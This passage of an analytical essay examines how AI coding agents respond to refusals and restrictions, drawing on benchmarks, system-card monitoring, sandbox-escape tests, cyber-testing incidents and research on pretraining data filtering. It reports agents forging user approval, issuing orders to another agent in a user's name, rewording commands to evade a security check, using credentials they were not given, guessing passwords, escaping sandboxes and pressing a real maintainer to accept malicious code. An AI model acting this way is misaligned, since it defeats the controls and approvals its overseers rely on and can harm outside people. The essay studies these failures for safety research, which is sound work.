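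Each agent had 15 runs at each of these obstacles. OpenCode, an open-source tool, was running a DeepSeek model.

| What the agent did | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused address: stopped and reported | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Refused address: tried the forbidden route | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Useless token: asked a person before anything destructive | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Useless token: used the token it had found | 0 | 0 | 9 |
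| Useless token: tried the destructive command | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In 44 of 45 runs at the refused address, the agent stopped and reported, which looks very different from the persistence in Boundary-Bench. Dhuri's agents had a written warning on the only other route, whereas the agents in Boundary-Bench had bare error messages and many approved routes. The difference fits the idea that agents respect a labelled barrier more than an unexplained failure, but the two studies also used different tasks and models.

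A single run can include more than one of the four responses. OpenCode asked a person in 11 of its 15 runs with the useless token and used the found token in 9, so it did both in at least five. In one run with the refused address, it tried the forbidden route, then stopped and reported. A researcher who recorded only the final message would have classed that run as good behaviour.

Dhuri's headline figures also include a third set of jobs, in which a document contains a planted instruction to send the agent's token to a new address. In some runs, a filter that he calls a gate blocked forbidden requests before they reached the service. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 gated steps, and all five attempts were OpenCode's. In runs without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45, six of them from OpenCode. But three of the five and three of the seven obeyed the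 planted instruction and were not responses to a refusal. Without that set of jobs, the figures are 2 of 60 with the gate and 4 of 30 without it.

Those counts also omit most uses of the found token, because Dhuri's main measure covers only requests to the forbidden routes. Those uses were also circumvention, and OpenCode's final messages left out three of the nine.

The samples are too small for firm conclusions. Claude Code and Codex CLI made no forbidden requests in 60 gated steps, but about one time in twenty, agents that make such requests in 5% of steps would also make none in 60. Dhuri also planned to test whether a page of written rules restrains agents by running them with and without the rules, both behind the gate and without it. Because of a mistake in his run script, only the gated runs included both versions. Every ungated run had a neutral file instead of the rules, so the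 study cannot show whether the rules reduce successful crossings.

The mistake did not affect one comparison, because both sides ran behind the gate. With no rules file, OpenCode used the found token in all five runs. With a rule against using credentials OpenCode had not been given, the token reached the service in none of five runs, though the gate blocked one attempt. A plain written rule may well have made the difference, but five runs are weak evidence, and Dhuri looked at many measures.

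### Judging an action and taking one

Models are much more cautious when asked whether an action should go ahead. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Kimi, in 30 configurations, on 106 workplace scenarios. Each scenario describes a proposed action and the evidence for and against it, and the model decides whether to proceed or hold. The models approved unsafe actions 1.0% of the time and held back authorised ones 28.1% of the time. Many of the authorised actions resembled a well-known scandal but came with signed evidence that the problem had been resolved.

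This test stops before the agent acts, so it is weak evidence that agents are too timid at boundaries. A model that would answer "hold" when shown a command and its risks may still issue that command on its twelfth attempt at a failing download, when nobody has framed it as a decision. Serdar and Mertayak cite another test, UnderSpecBench, in which agents carried out tasks with vague instructions and overstepped at least one boundary in between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs. The vagueness accounts for some of that, so the two results do not conflict, but a low rate of bad judgements is poor evidence that agents will rarely act badly.

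### One model at under 0.01% and at 100%

Developers can also look for circumvention in real work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's monitoring of its staff's use of the model, along with transcripts from tests. The public version, Fable 5.1, is the same model with more safeguards. In fewer than 0.01% of completions, the monitoring found the model getting round a restriction to achieve some version of what the user wanted.

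The cases resemble office misconduct more than hacking. One safeguard required the user's approval before a deletion, and the model forged the approval. In another case, a second AI agent declined to post a code review because no person had asked it to, so the model started a new agent and gave it the order in the user's name. When a malfunctioning security check blocked all its version-control commands, the model reworded a routine command so that the check would not recognise it, much as nurses worked around broken scanners. Another safeguard stopped the reworded command.

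In two of these cases, the model asked for permission, then circumvented the block by faking the answer. Someone reading a log that recorded only "approval received" would see nothing wrong.

A completion is a single response, and an agent may write hundreds of them in one job. Most meet no restriction. If one in a thousand met one (an invented figure), 0.01% of all completions would be 10% of those in which the model could have circumvented a restriction. The published rate is useful for estimating how many incidents a company will face. It is little help in judging what the model does when blocked, and it includes only the incidents that an automated monitor recognised.

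The same model did far worse in a test where every run contained an obstacle. Anthropic gave its models tasks on a simulated desktop that opened on a login page, but gave them no password. Every production Claude model tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials in 100% of runs. Mythos 5.1 also tampered more seriously with the simulated computer in about 20% of its runs.

Anthropic found a cause in its own training. A small fraction of the desktop tasks used in reinforcement learning opened on a login page without giving the model a password, and the model earned reward by guessing one. The habit then spread during training to desktops without this flaw. The company audited all its desktop environments and found that about half either rewarded some kind of hacking or made it possible. It removed those from future training runs until it could fix them.

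A desktop task behind a locked login page is nearly impossible to do honestly. Anthropic lists impossible tasks among the blind spots of its main behavioural audit, and it has found that models sometimes look for weaknesses in their containment when they cannot finish a task any other way. The refused download becomes this kind of task when the company has no approved copy and nobody answers the agent's request.

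### Sandboxes with a way out

Coding agents often work in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. Siren gives the model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something helpful outside it. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but they misused what they found much less often than earlier models did.

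*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures from a test in a weakened sandbox, probably this one. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the earlier Mythos 5 in 39%. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports that Mythos 5.2 is less prone to escape.

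Every scenario counted here contains a temptation, so the rates are much closer to the probability that an agent circumvents a block than the monitoring figure is. However, the model may not have been refused anything first. An agent that goes through an open gap may not have noticed any restriction, and telling it about the restriction helps a great deal. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that simple measures at deployment reduce how often models reach outside the sandbox by up to 96%. The measures they discuss include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, and giving it a way to report a weakness.

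Monitoring ordinary use would not have shown the difference between these models. Anthropic reported that Opus 5, which preceded Opus 5.5, also worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a rate it called comparable to Mythos 5's. But Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios. On Anthropic's behavioural audit, it also tried to reach outside its sandbox significantly more often than Mythos 5.1, which did so about as often as Opus 5.

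The 3.1% figure for Mythos 5.2 is too low an estimate for ordinary work if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. It voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a separate test in which a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suspicion probably doesn't fully explain the low figure, because Opus 5.5 scored almost the same and presumably voiced less suspicion.

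### Security tests that reached real systems

Some of the most widely reported incidents happened in tests where the agent's job was to break in. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network. AISI left internet access on and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

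Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs across all seven models that AISI tested. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If Mythos 5's 43 runs are among the 122, the other six models overstepped in 1 of 79 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, created false identities, and pressed one maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

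In these cases the agents failed to stay within the scope of a contest, and hacking write-ups rarely mention scope. In some runs the agents could still have finished the task as intended after being blocked. But AISI had asked them to attack something, and some of its prompts were misconfigured, so 9 in 43 is no guide to how Mythos 5 would respond to an office filter.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search through about 481 million transcripts. It found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems, and no others of similar severity. A rate of four in 481 million is misleading, because only a small part of those transcripts can have offered any chance of reaching an outside system. A first automated scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review. In all four incidents, the evaluators had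 told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation may explain the incidents as much as any readiness to ignore limits.

OpenAI has disclosed an incident in which agents faced an actual block. Its researchers said that agents involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face had been using an internal package store as a message board to share exploits and credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the system, revoked the credentials and deleted the board, but the agents re-created the board by another method and carried on. Arbital describes this move to the nearest unblocked strategy, though one incident cannot show how often agents would make it.

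### Mitchell and Hobbhahn on the same incidents

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave Scientific American opposing interpretations of these events. Mitchell sees an old problem in machine learning, in which a system finds an unexpected shortcut to its goal. People built these agents to find exploits and put them in flawed or permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. She thinks calling the agents rogue hides the decisions of the people who equipped them.

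Hobbhahn puts more weight on the agents' choices. Agents at several companies repeatedly took routes that their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. Developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this but have not managed to, so he suspects the behaviour is hard to remove. He adds that the science is too immature to show whether it is inevitable.

Mitchell's reading fits the AISI test well, but nobody had asked Fable 5.1 to hack when it invented a user's approval during ordinary office work. Dhuri's agents were also doing ordinary programming jobs. The login-page result still partly supports Mitchell's reading, because Anthropic's own training environments had rewarded the guessing.

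Hobbhahn's argument from incidents at several companies is reasonable, but the same incidents also show how much models differ. In the AISI test, one model accounted for nine of the ten runs in which anything happened. Hobbhahn was speaking in August 2026, before Anthropic reported the fall from 39% to about 3% in the weakened sandbox. That fall suggests developers can reduce the behaviour considerably, at least in a test. He could fairly answer that they haven't eliminated it, and that a 3% rate would still produce many incidents given how many tasks agents now handle.

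### What differences between models can show

Anthropic developed Mythos 5, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and probably trained them on much the same web text. The hacking write-ups, forum threads and AI fiction on the web can hardly have changed enough between these models to explain the gap between 39% and 3%. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from something else, most likely later training. This inference is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't publish its corpora, and the models may differ in size and in the synthetic text they were trained on.

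It is tempting to go on and conclude that the web text must therefore matter little. The formula for reinforcement learning shows why that does not follow. Let $o_0$ be the odds of circumvention in the model before this training. For model $i$, let $A_i$ be the extra reward that training gives to circumvention over the alternatives, which is negative if training penalises it. The odds after training are

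$$o_i=o_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_i}{\beta}\right),$$

and for two models with the same starting point and the same $\beta$,

$$\frac{o_1}{o_2}=\exp\!\left(\frac{A_1-A_2}{\beta}\right).$$

The starting odds cancel. Rates of 39% and 3.1% correspond to odds of about 0.64 and 0.032, a ratio of 20. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a difference in reward of 0.3 is enough to produce it. The same difference would produce the same ratio whether the text had left the starting model circumventing in half of all scenarios or in one in a thousand. The separate rates don't reveal $o_0$ either, because no one outside the company knows $A_1$ or $A_2$. (Real post-training is messier than the formula, but the difficulty remains: a comparison between models cannot measure the effect of something that all of them share.)

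Differences between developers are even harder to interpret. OpenCode with DeepSeek behaved worse than Claude Code in Dhuri's tests, but the two differ in pretraining text, later training and the software around the model. That software can have a large effect. In Boundary-Bench, the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, solved 71.9% of the unrestricted tasks in Codex and 34.5% in Grok Build, a coding tool from xAI.

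The login-page result has a similar gap. Reward for guessing passwords probably strengthened the habit, but Anthropic gives no figure for a base model on the same page. Default passwords appear in many router manuals and hacking tutorials, so a base model might have tried them too.

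## Whether removing the text would remove the behaviour

Comparing Anthropic's models with one another could not show how much the web text mattered, because they presumably all learned from it. A removal experiment would vary the text instead. Developers would train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without some kind of text, then give both the same post-training. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the reward term cancels and the starting odds remain:

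$$\frac{o^{\text{removed}}}{o^{\text{full}}}=\frac{o_0^{\text{removed}}}{o_0^{\text{full}}}.$$

If the removal cut the starting odds of circumvention tenfold, the finished agent's odds would also be ten times lower. (Real models would be less tidy, since an agent that never tries something in training never earns a reward for it.)

No one seems to have tested whether removing text about circumvention from a model's training data would remove the behaviour. Researchers have removed text on dangerous subjects such as bioweapons, and their results give some idea of what removal can do.

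### How the filters work

The filter that needs the least compute is a blocklist, which looks for particular words. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to bioweapons. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's blog post on the same work, also titled *Deep Ignorance*. The filter flagged any document with at least two of them, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A blocklist misses text that describes something dangerous in everyday words, and it flags a lot of harmless text. When O'Brien and colleagues had a classifier review the documents flagged in a late stage of training, it cleared almost half.

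A classifier takes context into account, but its accuracy depends on the examples that define its target. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they tested the detectors on text written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored best. But when the team used those instructions for a second check on the real corpus, a model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered text, probably because real web pages differ from the model-written ones.

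Both of these filters keep or discard whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) instead scores every token. In one version the model reads the flagged tokens but does not learn to predict them, and in another a placeholder replaces them. Single passages can matter. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. A token filter could in principle cut one line about disabling a proxy check and keep the rest of a useful thread. It would still miss text that builds an ability without looking related to it, because the classifier recognises a token's subject, not its effect on the model.

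### What happened when researchers removed a subject

| Study | Subject removed | Largest model | Result on that subject | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to bioweapons | 6.9 billion parameters | About chance on the stricter test | None found |
| Chen and colleagues | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "Medium" | Fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (chance is 25%) | No significant drop |
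| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion parameters | Near chance on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology |

Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard four-option test, so O'Brien and colleagues used a stricter version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times what models withstood when their developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining.

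Chen and colleagues found a much weaker effect. Their filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the model had beaten guessing, which they describe as a 33% reduction. Rathi and Radford found the largest effect. Their biggest token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the factor was about 30 instead of 7,000. Both factors grew with model size.

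Filtering can keep a model ignorant of a subject, but an agent may not need to know the subject in advance. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered models answered the biology questions well. An agent that can search the web or read a program's manual is in a similar position, so if it were inclined to get past a network filter, it could look up how.

### Attempts on security text

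Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) came closest to a removal experiment on security text in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, with or without about 40 million tokens each of cybersecurity papers, virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Models trained without a subject predicted text about it less well than models trained with it, but did nearly as well on everything else. In further tests with models of up to 5 billion parameters, the gap on the removed subjects was wider for larger models.

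Filtering worked much less well with incomplete labels. When half the documents had no labels, the filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model given 85% of the training. With the same labels missing, Roland and colleagues reduced that figure to 60% by steering what the model learns about each subject into a separate part of the network, which developers can then switch off. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage when labels for biology articles contained errors. Security text is likely to have poor labels, given that two teams' counts of it in FineWeb differed sixfold.

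Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicts research papers, which is very different from measuring what an agent does when a download is blocked. Every model was also trained on the ordinary code and web pages, which presumably included plenty of practical security advice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether filtering can limit skills, such as hacking, that are closely tied to useful ones.

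Indirect evidence suggests that hacking skill grows partly out of general programming ability. Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically on cybersecurity tasks, and attributes its skill at them to general improvement. Quartz (2026) reports that Opus 5 found vulnerabilities in 79.4% of tests, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but built working exploits for only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. However, Anthropic withheld training tasks rather than text, so Opus 5 may have read as many hacking write-ups in pretraining as any other model.

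Developers may be able to hold the skill back somewhat. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" while training Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi describes the model as better than Opus 4.6 overall but similar in cybersecurity.

### Why circumvention is harder to remove than facts

*On excluding dangerous information from training* suggests that a classifier for offensive security material would be easy to build and would exclude, for example, every published vulnerability record. That seems plausible for the records, but getting a package past an office filter seldom requires knowing about a particular software flaw. It may take a changed proxy setting or a different download address, and a model that had never read about either would be bad at programming.

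Defenders need most of the specialist knowledge too. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs offensive skills with defensive counterparts. For example, it pairs researching a target with monitoring one's own systems. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that marks hazardous sentences instead of deleting them. The method's keywords for cybersecurity include the processor instructions "push", "call" and "test", which are also common words in harmless programming text. The researchers also had to add harmless security text to the training to stop the model refusing too much, a step they had not needed for biology.

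Suppressing security knowledge in a finished model may be difficult for the same reason. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, searched for parts of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they could turn down to lower its scores on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The setting chosen for cybersecurity raised the model's score on questions not used in the search. This is weak evidence, because a model that small may have had little security knowledge to lose.

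A more basic difficulty is that propensity depends on the proportion of refusals that are followed by circumvention, whereas knowledge depends more on the number of examples. Removing every hacking write-up hardly changed the total in the invented example of the refused download, where circumvention followed 30% of the refusals in troubleshooting threads. Suppose a filter now deletes 90% of those threads, whatever they advise. Circumvention still follows 30% of the refusals in the remaining threads. The total falls from 0.197 to about 0.076, but only because workplace documents now carry more weight. The model has also lost 90% of its troubleshooting advice.

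A filter that deleted 90% of the threads containing a circumvention, and no others, would do better. It would remove 27% of all threads and bring the total down to about 0.042. But it would have to recognise circumvention, and neither a blocklist nor a token classifier can detect a permission that nobody wrote down. If the filter removed every case of someone loosening a control, it would also remove advice that a laptop's owner is entitled to use.

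### The case for keeping bad examples

Even a perfect filter might be a mistake if a model has to understand a behaviour to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. More toxic text generally made the models more toxic before any attempt to reduce it, but it also made the toxicity easier to reduce afterwards. The best results came when around 10% of the data was from 4chan.

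The table gives toxicity on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. Preference training teaches the model from pairs of better and worse answers.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
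| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Strong steering, which produced the 2.6, noticeably damaged the models' general ability to predict text, especially in the model trained with toxic text. Weak steering did little damage. It left the model trained with toxic text less toxic on these prompts than strong steering left the clean model, although the clean model did better on a second set of prompts. The toxic text helped ordinary fine-tuning very little.

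Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. They define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature,

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a unit vector. If a model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may lie close to those for unrelated things, and pushing against it disturbs them too. In a toy model, entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of a rare feature. In the larger models, toxic text made it slightly easier to detect toxicity from the internal activity, by about one percentage point on average. That fits the explanation, but it is a small change to account for such large differences in steering.

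O'Brien and colleagues found the opposite for biology, where removing the text gave the more durable safeguard. They suggest that keeping bad examples helps with propensities, such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge. Facts, by contrast, come from a small number of documents, so a model that never reads those documents has little to recover. They say this is speculation, but it reconciles the two results well.

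Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. Removing the tokens seems to have helped because the model only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. But filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, two subjects within the removed area.

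An agent whose download is blocked has to make a fine distinction between authorised and unauthorised changes to settings. If filtering removed examples of both from the training data, developers would probably find it harder to teach the difference. Removing exploit guides could also make an agent less skilled at getting past a restriction without making it less inclined to try.

Even so, adding more forum threads might not help. The 4chan posts were openly abusive, so a model could learn from them what toxicity looks like, but circumvention in a forum thread is seldom so obvious. Incident reports and studies of workarounds would be better material, because they describe the restriction and explain why bypassing it was wrong.

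### Exploits learned without human text

Even if every account of circumvention were removed, an agent might still discover it through trial and error. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), is a well-known example that predates today's language-model agents. Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two teams of simulated agents in a world of walls, ramps and movable boxes. The agents read no human text and got no direct reward for touching the objects.

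After about 25 million rounds, the hiders learned to build shelters from the objects. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. Later, seekers used a ramp to get on top of a box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that this "box surfing" was possible because the simulation let agents apply a force to themselves even when not standing on the ground. The researchers had already fixed an earlier exploit, in which agents ran away forever because the world had no edges.

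The agents therefore found ways past obstacles that they cannot have learned from write-ups, forum advice or stories about rogue AI. This supports Yudkowsky's concern about search, since the physics allowed box surfing and the agents were rewarded when it succeeded. But box surfing was not circumvention in the full sense, because no rule forbade it and the agents had no concept of permission to ignore. They were also supposed to get into the shelter, much as a contestant is supposed to capture the flag.

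For a language model, removing text might delay such a discovery without preventing it. Suppose the removal lowered the chance of trying some circumvention from one in 10,000 refusals to one in a million. A model that encountered 100,000 refusals in training would have about a 10% chance of ever trying it. A model that encountered 100 million would try it about a hundred times, and reward could then make it common. The seekers played roughly 100 million rounds before they used ramps.

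Those probabilities are invented, and the hide-and-seek results are no basis for estimating real ones. The agents began with roughly random movements, while a language model begins with habits learned from text. How soon the agents found box surfing depended on the simulator's flaws, the layout of the world and pressure from the other team. An office network has different flaws, and the experiment had no equivalent to asking the administrator.
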